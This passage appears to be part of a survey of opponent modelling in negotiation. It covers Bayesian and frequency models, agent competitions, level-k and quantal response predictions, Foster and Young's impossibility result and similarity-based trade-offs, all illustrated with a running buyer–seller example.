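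The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov's program considers every possible ranking of the issues and, for each issue, several shapes that the counterpart's preferences might take. The counterpart may want as much as possible, as little as possible or some amount in between. With n issues and m shapes there are n! × mⁿ combinations. With ten shapes, that is 12 million for five issues and 36 quadrillion for ten. To make larger negotiations manageable, the program updates each issue's weight and shape separately, using the current averages for everything else. Ten issues then require only about 200 probabilities.

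In one test, the Bayesian program played a dealer negotiating four issues with a buyer, with 810,000 possible deals. It reached an agreement worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. A program that considered only its own preferences got 0.64 and left the buyer with 0.56. In a negotiation with ten issues, the Bayesian program still did well, but without prior knowledge of the subject it sometimes made offers that were worse for both sides than an earlier offer. The opponent used the same strategy in all of these tests.

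### When the assumed schedule is wrong

Ana's conclusion depends heavily on the targets she assumes. If she had assumed a target of 0.6 for Ben's first offer, that offer would have favoured the opposite hypothesis by about 20 to 1, because 0.79 is closer to 0.6 than 0.91 is. With an assumed target of 0.5, the second offer would have raised the odds for this wrong hypothesis to about 2,400 to 1.

She can protect herself by allowing for a larger error, but she then learns more slowly. With an error of 0.2, the mistaken target of 0.6 favours the wrong hypothesis by only 2 to 1. However, two offers read with the right targets raise her belief in the correct hypothesis to only 0.68.

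Ana can't tell from Ben's offers which targets are right. The offers fit perfectly if he cares most about early payment and his targets are 0.91 and 0.82, and equally well if he cares most about price and his targets are 0.79 and 0.58. In the second case he is conceding faster. Ana faced the same ambiguity with his past behaviour. Ben's patience makes it worse here, because a seller who needs money soon may both care more about early payment and concede faster.

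Ana can consider several schedules at once. If she thinks targets of 0.9 and 0.8 are as likely as 0.6 and 0.5, her belief that early payment matters more rises to 0.59 after the first offer and 0.85 after the second. This helps only if one of the schedules she considers is roughly right.

### Frequency models

Ana could also notice that Ben lowered his price but kept the same payment date, and conclude that the date probably matters more to him. She doesn't need to assume a concession schedule to do this.

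Frequency models apply the same idea by counting. They give more weight to issues whose terms rarely change from one offer to the next, and a higher score to terms that appear often. If Ben proposes a March handover for the van six times, April three times and May once, a frequency model ranks March first, then April, then May.

Counting how often each issue changes can mislead when concessions come in different sizes. Suppose Ben puts a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on the payment date, but there are only two possible dates. Switching to the worse date would reduce his utility by 0.4, while he can lower the price in steps that each reduce it by 0.05. If he prefers small concessions, he will change the price in every offer and leave the date alone. A frequency model would then wrongly assign more weight to the date.

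### How much the models help

Programs with opponent models have competed in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition every year since 2010. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012) that the top three programs in both 2010 and 2011 did not model their opponents, yet beat programs that did. They suggested two explanations. A poor model can lead a program to make offers its opponent dislikes. Computing a model also takes time, so the program can try fewer offers before a real-time deadline.

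To test the models on their own, the researchers took them out of the competing programs and put each into the same four simple negotiators, which differed only in how fast they conceded. These faced eight opponents in seven scenarios, each with between 27 and 188,160 possible deals. For comparison, the negotiators also played with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. Some matches had a three-minute limit, and in others the clock stopped while a program was computing. Running all 17,920 matches on one computer would take almost two months.

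| Model | Average utility with a three-minute limit | Average utility with unlimited thinking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Slow models performed worse under the time limit. Smith was the best model without a time limit, but with a three-minute limit it completed only about 4,700 rounds on average, compared with 7,200 for HardHeaded. Using Hindriks and Tykhonov's model was better than using no model when there was no time limit, but worse when there was one.

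Frequency models beat the Bayesian ones even when time didn't matter. Baarslag and colleagues attribute this to their weaker assumptions about how an opponent bargains. One opponent, IAMcrazyHaggler, made random offers and followed no concession schedule. Against it, frequency models gained 0.03 to 0.04, close to the gain from perfect knowledge, while the Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model. A frequency model treats everything such an opponent has offered as about equally good, which was correct in this case.

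The average gains were small. With a time limit, the best model added 0.0135, or 84 percent of what perfect knowledge would have added. Perfect knowledge added 0.041 in the largest scenario and almost nothing in the smallest ones. It also helped much more against two of the stubborn opponents than against those that conceded quickly. But the experiment probably understates how much a model can help, because the negotiators followed a fixed schedule for how much to concede and used the model only to choose between offers they valued about equally.

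Baarslag and colleagues believe that the competition winners would have done better with a frequency model, but they did not add one to the winning programs. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program with a frequency model that came second in the 2022 competition, 0.001 behind the winner. The same program finished tenth in a later comparison by other researchers. Neither result shows how much the frequency model contributed.

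The matches with a time limit lasted thousands of rounds, but Ben might make only ten offers. In a negotiation that short, Ana can learn more from each offer by checking how well it fits a few plausible hypotheses about his preferences than by just counting his terms, as long as she doesn't make strict assumptions about how he concedes. If only a few deals are possible, as in the smallest scenario, a formal model is unlikely to be worth her time.

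### Programs that bargain with people

People don't reliably follow the strategies that researchers build into programs. Lin, Kraus and colleagues designed the QOAgent to negotiate with people whose rationality is limited (*Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*, 2008). Lin and Kraus describe how it works in *Automated Negotiations*.

The program starts with a short list of possible types of counterpart, each with its own additive utility function. For example, one type may care about the long-term effects of an agreement, while another has a narrower outlook. Whenever the counterpart makes an offer or responds to one, the program updates the probability of each type using Bayes' rule. It then chooses its offers by giving weight to the worst case instead of maximising its expected utility. Delay can raise or lower each side's payoff, and either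 side can walk away.

Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues (2006), in *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents*, found that the first version of the program did significantly better than people in one of the two roles they tested, but not in the other. In the 2008 study, which covered two scenarios, the program reached more agreements than people did and, in most cases, got significantly better deals for itself than people in the same role. According to Lin and Kraus, the two sides' combined utility was also higher than when two people negotiated with each other.

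The comparison was between the whole program and human negotiators, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning the counterpart's type. The program also can't model someone who fits none of the types on its list, and it performs poorly when a negotiation has many offers. If Ana borrowed the method, she would first need to make a sensible list of types, perhaps from what she already knows about sellers who need money quickly and sellers who don't.

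Another program that Lin and Kraus review shows that estimating preferences isn't enough to negotiate well. It estimated its counterpart's preferences from past offers and conceded gradually. People playing the buyer did slightly better against it than a copy of the program did in the same role. Its designers thought people did better because they made the program concede more than they conceded themselves.

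### Adding what the counterpart says

Ben will probably talk as well as make offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. A language model first reduces each statement to a simple claim, such as "this issue is important" or "this option is better than that one". The method then calculates how likely the speaker would be to make that claim under each hypothesis. It sets the probability that someone calls an issue important equal to that issue's share of the total weight.

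Ben would say that he needs the money soon with probability 0.7 if early payment matters more to him and 0.3 if price does. Combined with his first offer, that statement would raise Ana's belief that early payment matters more from 0.65 to 0.81.

Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated dispute over a sports facility. GPT-4.1, a relatively old OpenAI model, played all six parties, which negotiated over five issues for up to 24 rounds. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. They ran each method 500 times. The agreement rates below are for negotiations in which every party used the method, and the errors are for the estimates made by the party leading the negotiation.

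| Method | All six parties agreed | At least five agreed, including both with a veto | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers and language combined | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Language model estimates preferences directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | not measured |

Adding language helped the parties reach deals that everyone accepted, although slightly fewer negotiations ended with at least five parties agreeing. When only the leading party used the method, the rate of full agreement was 46 percent, almost the same as the 45 percent for offers alone. The evidence comes from one scenario and one language model, so the improvement could easily be larger or smaller in other settings.

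The estimates' average error was a poor guide to their usefulness. Direct estimates by the language model were more accurate on average than estimates based on offers alone, but led to far fewer full agreements. The parties may have failed to act on what they knew, or the direct estimates may have been wrong in ways that mattered more. If Ben's true weight on early payment is 0.70, an estimate of 0.48 is closer than one of 0.95. But with the estimate of 0.48, Ana would think he cares more about price than early payment, and might offer to pay more in return for paying later. With the estimate of 0.95, she would know to give way on the payment date.

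### Misleading offers

Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties' statements are broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could give less weight to someone whose words don't match their offers. Without such a correction, Ben could influence the model by repeating himself. If he said in four separate rounds that he needed the money soon, the method would treat each statement as new evidence, and together they would shift the odds by about 30 to 1, more than the 20 to 1 shift from his two offers.

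Ben could lose more by misleading Ana with offers. Suppose he cares most about early payment but wants her to think that price matters more to him. He could insist on his ideal price and give way on the date, to 0.7 and then 0.4. But if she accepted the second offer, it would be worth only 0.58 to him, compared with 0.82 for his real second offer.

Ben can hide his weights more easily than he can make them look reversed. If he concedes equally on both issues, his offers are worth the same under either hypothesis, so Ana learns nothing about which issue matters more to him. He loses little by this if she accepts, but it makes his offers less attractive to her. In the table, Ana wants the opposite terms to Ben but, being patient, puts a weight of 0.7 on price and only 0.3 on the date.

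| Ben's offer, by his score on date and price | Worth to Ben | Worth to Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open about his priorities: 1 and 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Hiding them: 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Open about his priorities: 1 and 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Hiding them: 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Offers that hide Ben's priorities are worth less than half as much to her as offers that reveal them, so she is more likely to refuse them. If each month of delay hurts Ben, keeping his priorities secret may do him more harm than good.

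Some programs add randomness to make themselves harder to model. Shymanski's program picks each offer at random from a range around its current target. At the coarsest setting he describes, the range widens from 0.05 on either side of the target at the start to 0.2 at the deadline. The randomness is most useful against a counterpart the program will meet again, because a negotiator that never changes its behaviour becomes predictable over time.

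A little variety in Ben's offers can reveal more than he intends. He values immediate payment at a price scoring 0.7 about the same as his ideal price with a date scoring 0.87. If Ana knew that these two offers were equally good to him, she could tell that he would give up 0.30 on price to gain 0.13 on the date. She would then have the exchange rate she needs without assuming anything about how fast he concedes. She can't make this comparison when his offers vary more in their value to him.

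### Signs that the model does not fit

Ana's beliefs may barely change after several offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest treating this as a sign that the model isn't learning anything, perhaps because the counterpart is making offers almost at random. They recommend conceding very slowly in that case and waiting for an acceptable offer.

A hypothesis can be wrong even when the model gives it a high probability, so she should also check how well it fits the offers. When she assumed a target of 0.6 for Ben's first offer, the model gave a high probability to the hypothesis that price mattered more to him. But even under that hypothesis, the offer was worth 0.79 to him, above the target by almost twice the error she had allowed for. If several offers miss their targets in the same direction, she has probably misjudged how fast he is conceding.

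Ana can learn more by proposing terms that Ben has already offered. Shymanski's program does this when it would otherwise have to make an offer that is worse for itself, on the assumption that the opponent should accept terms it offered earlier. If Ben refuses, his circumstances may have changed, or he may now expect to get more. In either case, Ana should stop using his earlier offers as a guide to what he would accept.

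An issue on which the other party never changes position needs a separate test. If Ben always asks for immediate payment, a frequency model will give the payment date a high weight, and so will many Bayesian models. But he may have a bill due that day and be unable to accept a later date at any price. Ana can test this by offering him much more money for a short delay. If he still refuses, she should treat the date as a minimum requirement.

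If a Bayesian model and a simple count of Ben's concessions give different estimates of his preferences, Ana can ask him which of two of her own offers he prefers. He could still bluff, but she can interpret his answer without guessing where he is on his concession schedule.

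## Predicting the other party's next move

Even if Ana knew exactly what Ben wanted, she might not be able to predict his next move. His best move often depends on what he expects her to do, and he may not work out what his best move is.

Suppose Ana and Ben each write down a price for Ben's later units in the project and seal it in an envelope. If her price is at least as high as his, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise there is no deal. Both know that the units are worth 1.72 to him and 4.29 to her. If Ben expects her to write 4, he does best to write 4 as well, and if he expects 2, he does best to write 2. Ana should likewise match the price she expects from him. Both writing the same price is therefore a Nash equilibrium for any price between 1.72 and 4.29, meaning each party's choice is a best reply to the other's. So even though Ana knows both parties' preferences perfectly, she can't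 tell which price Ben will write.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In a Nash equilibrium, each party correctly expects what the other will do. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players and may choose at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

For example, in one guessing game, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The players' preferences are clear, because everyone wants to win. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player picks 22 and a level-3 player picks 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, since at any higher average people would want to go lower.

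Someone who picks 0 will lose if the others stop after a step or two of reasoning. If half the others are at level 1 and half at level 2, the average is about 28 and the winning number is 18.5. A player needs to reason slightly further than the others, but can't work out how far that is from knowing what they want.

### Allowing for errors

Level-k players always give the best reply to what they expect. Quantal response models let them make mistakes, using the same assumption of noisy rationality that Ana used to infer Ben's preferences from his choices. A player choosing between options A and B picks A with probability

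1 / (1 + exp(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the option's expected utility and a larger η means fewer errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player also correctly expects how often the other will make each choice.

The table shows one of the games used to illustrate the experiment in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). The options are renamed here, and Ana and Ben are the two players.

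| | Ana plays Left | Ana plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben plays Top | Ben 17, Ana 20 | Ben 30, Ana 7 |
| Ben plays Bottom | Ben 34, Ana 2 | Ben 15, Ana 2 |

If Ben thinks Ana will choose at random, he expects 23.5 points from Top and 24.5 from Bottom. If he thinks further, he will notice that Left is never worse for her than Right and is sometimes better. Bottom gives him twice as many points as Top if she chooses Left.

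If players choose the better of two options 73 percent of the time when it is worth 10 points more (an η of 0.1), the models give different predictions for Ben.

| Model | Probability that Ben plays Bottom |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 100% |
| Level 1, without errors | 100% |
| Level 1, with errors | 52% |
| Level 2, with errors | 65% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 62% |

All of them favour Bottom, but they differ greatly in how much Ana should rely on it.

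### How well the models predict people

Zhu and colleagues recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games like this one, about 17 times as many games as Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled in 2017 for the largest earlier analysis. Each participant played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, and didn't learn how they had done until the end. The results therefore show how people play a game they have never seen before.

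The researchers also trained a neural network to predict choices from the payoffs alone, without a theory of how people reason. They measured how much of the network's improvement over predicting an even split of choices each theory achieved. In a preprint of the same title, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) also reported how much of the variation between games each model explained.

| Model | Share of the network's improvement | Variation left unexplained |
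| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 78% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 29% |
| Level 1 with errors and risk aversion | 82% | 25% |
| Level 2 with errors, risk aversion and separate beliefs about the opponent's errors | 86% | 21% |
| Level-k with reasoning depth and errors that depend on the game | 97% | 11% |
| Neural network | 100% | 8% |

Nash equilibrium did even worse than its 22 percent suggests. Its average squared error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for predicting an even split in every game. Its predictions tend to be certain where people's choices are divided, and squaring the errors gives extra weight to confident mistakes.

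There is less left to understand than the network's remaining 8 percent error suggests. Each game had only about 39 decisions, so the share of people choosing an option would vary by chance. A rough calculation suggests that this variation accounts for more than half of the error.

But these figures give the share of people who choose each option, and Ana wants to predict one person. If 70 percent of people in Ben's position play Bottom, a perfect model of the group will still be wrong about him 30 percent of the time, unless she knows something that distinguishes him from the others.

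The theories improved most when Zhu and colleagues let the error rate depend on the game. People made fewer errors in games where one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They made more errors when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when their own payoffs varied widely, or when they stood to win more than their opponent. Such features explained about a third of the differences in estimated error rates. In a follow-up experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their answers in games rated as more complex based on these features, though both correlations were only about 0.24.

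Participants seemed to be affected more by how hard it was to find their own best reply than by how hard it was to predict their opponent. Ana can therefore make Ben's response easier to predict by giving him a simple choice. The exact numbers may not apply to him, because the participants were strangers who couldn't talk to each other and were choosing between two options for a bonus of at most 50 cents.

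### Negotiators who move one issue at a time

In a negotiation with several issues, Ben may work on his goals one at a time instead of comparing whole deals. Selten's aspiration adaptation theory describes this approach, and Rosenfeld and Kraus tested the theory on negotiations and some simple problems.

Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 53 people to describe their strategies for buying a television when prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200 and each visit to a shop costs 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as a price is below 789, however many shops the shopper has already visited. Five judges classified the answers. On average, they thought that about 28 people would hold out for a target price but, after a certain number of shops, give up and take the cheapest television they had seen.

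These shoppers lower their standards even though their tastes and prospects have not changed. Ben might do the same. If he has privately decided to hold out for three rounds, he may accept an offer in the fourth that he refused in the first, and Ana would be wrong to conclude that he has become more impatient.

Rosenfeld and Kraus studied negotiations over the terms of a job and over an international tobacco agreement. In a typical offer, people asked for more on one or two issues and less on one or two others. The importance of an issue was a poor predictor of whether they would change their position on it. In the tobacco negotiation, the size of an aid fund made up half of the utility, but people changed their position on other issues more often.

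In the job negotiation, the agreements were worth 20 percent less than the equilibrium strategies would have brought, and in the tobacco negotiation they were worth 60 percent less. But a program that played the equilibrium strategy often failed to reach any agreement with people.

Rosenfeld and Kraus's evidence is about how people negotiated, and they didn't test whether the theory could predict a particular person's next offer. People might also change one or two issues at a time because it makes offers easier to compare. Still, Ana will probably predict Ben's next concession better by noticing which issue he is working on than by calculating which concession would matter least to him.

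### Beliefs about beliefs

Ana and Ben are each trying to predict the other. His next move may depend on what he thinks she believes about his lowest price, and her move may depend on what she thinks he thinks she believes. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so anyone calculating a move has to stop at some level.

Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz, in *Resource Bounded Decision-Theoretic Bargaining with Finite Interactive Epistemologies*, modelled a seller who predicts a buyer's responses and keeps lowering the price until the buyer accepts. The simplest buyer accepts any price that leaves a fixed profit. A more sophisticated buyer has beliefs about how the seller lowers the price, and waits if a better offer seems likely. The most sophisticated seller they studied allows for both kinds of buyer, so it must work out what the sophisticated buyer would learn from each price.

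Each possible price is either part of the seller's plan or not, so each additional price doubles the number of possible plans. With ten possible prices there are 1,024 plans, and with 46 there are about 70 trillion. Working backwards from the end of the negotiation doesn't help in general, because the number of possible belief states grows even faster.

Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz found two ways to save time. First, their program stored the answer to every situation it solved. Many situations recurred, so with 46 prices it needed only 174 computations, which took about 18 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Second, the program could consider only ten prices, which reduced the time to about 3 seconds and the seller's expected profit by 7 percent. But this seller considered only three classes of buyer and followed the regress for only two steps.

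If the list of hypotheses is limited, the other party's offers can also rule out all of them. In one of Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz's examples, a buyer considers two ways in which the seller might lower the price, and both are wrong. The third price rules out one of them. The other fits until the buyer accepts, but the next price would have ruled it out too, leaving the buyer with no explanation for the seller's prices. Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz suggest always giving some probability to a seller who picks prices at random, since no price can rule that out. If Ana did the same with Ben, she would always have a hypothesis left, but the hypothesis that he picks at random would tell her little about his next offer.

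### Spending time on the other party's problem

The more time Ana spends working out Ben's position, the less she has to work out her own. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats how each party divides its thinking time as part of its strategy.

The main example is two delivery companies that might save money by combining their routes. Each has limited time, which it can spend planning its own routes, the other company's routes or joint routes. When time runs out, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan, so the quality of that plan sets the company's reservation value.

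A company that knows it won't be making the offer should work only on its own routes, so that it has the best possible fallback, and accept any offer at least as good as that fallback. The company making the offer must choose between working on its own routes and working on a joint plan. Suppose it has time to produce either a plan for itself worth 6 or a joint plan worth 12, and the other company's own plan will be worth 4. It should work on the joint plan, offer 4 and keep 8. If the joint plan would be worth only 9, it would keep 5, so it should work on its own routes and get 6.

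In this example, both companies know in advance how good each plan will be, and neither gains by studying the other's routes. If the results are uncertain, the company making the offer may gain from studying the other's problem, because a better estimate of the other's fallback helps it avoid offering too much or too little.

Working out the best way to divide the time can itself take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the running time of Larson and Sandholm's method grows exponentially with the square of the number of planning steps. If neither company knows who will make the offer, each has a reason to work on both its fallback and the joint plan, and the best balance depends on what the other is working on. Ana would then have to predict what Ben had spent his time thinking about before she could predict his offer.

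### A game in which good predictions defeat themselves

More time and computing power would help with all of these difficulties. But Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games even perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever method they use.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Every day, Ana and Ben each show Heads or Tails. Ana wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they don't, and the prize depends on what they showed.

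| | Ben shows Heads | Ben shows Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana shows Heads | Ben buys Ana an ice cream | Ana buys Ben a coke |
| Ana shows Tails | Ana buys Ben a bag of chips | Ben buys Ana a milkshake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes the prizes. If the prize were always a dollar and both cared only about money, they would both know the only equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with equal probability.

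Ben has alternated between Tails and Heads for ten days, and Tails is next in the pattern. Ana predicts Tails and decides to show Tails too. But if Ben is good at predicting her, he expects this and shows Heads. Her prediction was reasonable, but it failed because she was going to act on it. Any prediction that makes either player certain to show a particular side fails in the same way. If both players were certain of what to show and both predicted correctly, one of them would want to switch.

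They can therefore both be right only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other correctly predicts the probabilities. But a rational player chooses at random only when Heads and Tails are exactly equally good for them. Suppose buying a prize costs Ben 1 unit of utility, chips are worth 1 to him and a coke is worth 1.5. He is indifferent only if he thinks the probability that Ana will show Heads is exactly 4/9, or 0.444... If he thinks it is 0.44, showing Heads is worth 0.12 to him and showing Tails 0.10, so he will certainly show Heads.

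Ben's prediction depends on what he believed at the start and what has happened since. Ten days of play can go in about a million ways, so he can make at most about a million different predictions on the eleventh day. But his tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that one of those predictions makes him exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true on every other day. Therefore, on any given day, at least one of the players is making a bad prediction.

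### Why patience does not help

The economist James Jordan first used this argument in 1993. It assumes that players care only about today's prize, but patient players might lose on purpose today to learn something or to influence the other player's later moves. Foster and Young showed that the problem remains even when players are patient.

Their proof first assumes that both players learn to predict well. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and each can avoid losing much on average by tossing a fair coin every day. So neither can expect to gain much from then on. If Ben were nearly certain to show Heads, Ana would know this and could make a substantial gain, which contradicts the previous step. Both must therefore choose at random for many days in a row.

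Ben is willing to do that only if showing Heads on all of those days would be exactly as good for him as showing Tails on all of them. With the rest of his tastes fixed, this is true for at most one overall level of utility from showing Heads. Because his tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that he has exactly that level is zero.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- Two players repeat a game with finitely many actions. Before any differences in taste, one player's gain equals the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both to use all of their actions at random.
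- A single random draw before the game slightly changes each player's payoffs. Both know the range of possible changes, but each sees only their own.
- Both see every past action and base their forecasts only on those actions.
- Both choose exactly the best plan given their forecasts. They can be as patient or impatient as they like, as long as their discount factors are below 1.

Then, for almost every draw of tastes, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium. A player counts as learning if the average squared difference between their forecast probabilities and the other player's true intentions shrinks to zero over time, which allows for occasional mistakes.

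The failure occurs because, when both players are learning, each one's learning makes the other's behaviour more complicated to learn, as Young (2008) later summarised in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling*.

### A grain of truth

Foster and Young describe an earlier result that seems to point the other way. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict each other with probability one if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

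A small initial probability is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. If Ana thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Ben alternates and a 99 percent chance that he tosses a fair coin, each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds that he alternates. After ten such days, she is 91 percent confident that he does.

John Nachbar objected that rational players may find this condition very hard to meet. In the game with private tastes, Ana and Ben might each believe that the other tosses a weighted coin every day, and consider every possible weight. Once Ana has an estimate of Ben's weight, one side will almost certainly be slightly better for her, and she will show that side for sure. She will switch between Heads and Tails as her estimate changes, whereas a weighted coin lands at random with fixed odds. Each player has therefore ruled out the other's real strategy from the start. Nachbar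 argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the strategies rational players would adopt if they held those beliefs.

Adding a random player to the list, as Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz suggest, doesn't solve this problem in a game that never ends. A random player could produce any finite series of moves, but if it is the only hypothesis left, Ana will predict even odds every day, even when Ben follows a definite rule.

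In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a set of strategies that does meet the condition. The set includes every strategy a computer could carry out, as well as the best strategies for players whose beliefs cover the whole set. To avoid circularity, the construction uses an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. A real computer could only approximate this device.

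Leike and co-authors' construction doesn't contradict Foster and Young. If both players' beliefs contained a grain of truth in matching pennies with private tastes, they would learn to predict each other, by Kalai and Lehrer's result. For almost every draw of tastes, at least one player doesn't learn to do so, so at least one must lack the grain of truth. Leike and co-authors also showed that some players come close to equilibrium in unfamiliar surroundings. These players pick one of their hypotheses at random and act for a while as if it were true, so they can behave randomly without being indifferent between their actions. Foster and Young's players behave randomly only when they are indifferent.

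### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies even when the players know each other's tastes almost exactly, because the range of uncertainty can be very small. It strongly illustrates how little preferences may reveal about the next move. But it doesn't show that preferences are impossible to learn. Ana could find out that Ben prefers coke to chips by asking him or watching him shop, and still not know which side of the coin he will show tomorrow.

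An outside observer may have an easier task than the players. In games like matching pennies, a player can assume that the opponent will show Heads as often in future as in the past, and reply to that. Foster and Young point out that when both players do this, their long-run frequencies of Heads and Tails approach the equilibrium frequencies. An observer could then predict how often each side will come up over a year. Ana could similarly learn how often sellers in Ben's position accept a given price, even if she can't predict each step of her own negotiation with him.

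The theorem also assumes that players always choose their best reply. When Heads was worth 0.12 to Ben and Tails 0.10, he was certain to show Heads. With the same payoffs, a person who makes errors might show Heads only slightly more than half the time. Such a player behaves randomly without being exactly indifferent, so the proof no longer works. Ana might find it easier to predict a slightly careless Ben's probabilities than a perfectly rational Ben's, although the theorem doesn't show that she would succeed.

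Conflict of interest matters most for trade. In matching pennies, if both players predicted correctly, the one about to lose would want to change their move, which would make the other's prediction wrong. In the envelope example, if Ana expects Ben to write 3 and writes 3, and he foresees this, he will write 3 too, as she expected. Foster and Young do extend their result to any game with a finite number of players and actions, if the random changes to the payoffs can be large. But they then show only that learning fails with some positive probability, which may be tiny.

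Parts of a negotiation can resemble matching pennies. Ben may claim to have another buyer, and Ana can spend time or money checking the claim. If he expects her to check, he will tell the truth. But if she expects the truth, she won't check, and then he gains by lying. Ana may never learn to predict when he is bluffing, however long they deal with each other.

Ana can often avoid predicting Ben's next move. If she offers him 3 units for his later ones and he believes the offer is final, he doesn't have to guess what she will do next and only has to decide whether the 3 units are worth more to him than the later ones. If they are, Ana doesn't need to know whether he was bluffing about having another buyer.

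## Turning an uncertain model into offers

If Ana makes a final offer, she doesn't have to predict Ben's next move, but she still has to choose the terms. Her estimate of his preferences is rough, so she needs offers that are likely to suit him even if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

### Moving towards the other side without giving anything up

In the van negotiation, Ben puts a weight of 0.7 on early payment and 0.3 on price, and Ana's weights are the reverse. Ana doesn't know his weights. She has offered terms that score 0.3 for him on the payment date and 0.2 on price, and he has asked for terms that score 1 and 0.4.

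*Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) describes a way to improve such an offer. Ana considers all the packages worth exactly as much to her as her last offer, and picks the one most similar to Ben's last offer. Ben would presumably accept terms he proposed himself, so there is a reasonable chance he will accept something close to them.

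The similarity between two packages is

v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …,

where s₁ is how close they are on the first issue, from 0 to 1, and v₁ is the weight Ana thinks Ben gives that issue. If she has no idea, she uses equal weights, as in this table.

| Offer, by Ben's score on date and price | Worth to Ana | Similarity to Ben's last offer | Worth to Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 and 0.20 (her last offer) | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
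| 0 and 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.77 and 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Ana should offer to pay much earlier at her ideal price. This doubles the offer's value to Ben and leaves her no worse off. She found it without knowing his weights because she knows her own, and she loses less by moving towards him on the date than on price. The method fails if Ben cares even more about price than she does, since the new offer would then be slightly worse for him than the old one.

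A wrong guess about Ben's weights can do more harm than no guess. If Ana believed that Ben put a weight of 0.8 on price, she would judge the second row most similar to his offer, although it is worth only 0.10 to him.

The method also works for issues that have no natural scale. In one of Faratin and colleagues' examples, a dealer offers a green car in ten weeks for £27,000, and the customer asks for a yellow one immediately for £21,000. The dealer's program compares colours by warmth, brightness and visibility, which makes red much closer to yellow than violet is. It considers three packages worth about the same to the dealer and proposes a yellow car in five weeks for £28,132. A red car in twelve weeks for £26,568 comes a close second, and a customer who cared only about price would have preferred it.

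With many issues, there are too many packages to check. The program therefore starts from the counterpart's last offer and moves in small steps towards packages worth as much to itself as its own last offer. At each step it generates random packages that are slightly better for itself and keeps the one most similar to the counterpart's offer. The average running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

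Faratin and colleagues tested the program on negotiations over price, quality, time and a penalty for breaking the contract. Knowing the order of the counterpart's priorities helped about as much as knowing the exact weights. Random weights led to much worse offers for the counterpart than equal weights did. When the program searched five packages per step, the new offer was usually no better for the counterpart than the old one, and often worse. With 100 packages it generally improved, and 200 added little. These results come from single runs with one pair of weights, so they don't show how well the method does on average.

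Two negotiators who only make trade-offs may never agree, because neither accepts a lower overall value. The researchers therefore also tried a strategy that makes trade-offs until the two sides' offers stop getting closer, then lowers its own target by 0.05. Two programs using this strategy reached the best joint result, but they needed 19 of the 20 available rounds. Two programs that alternated between trade-offs and ordinary concessions agreed after 13 rounds, with a lower joint result.

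### Offering a choice of packages

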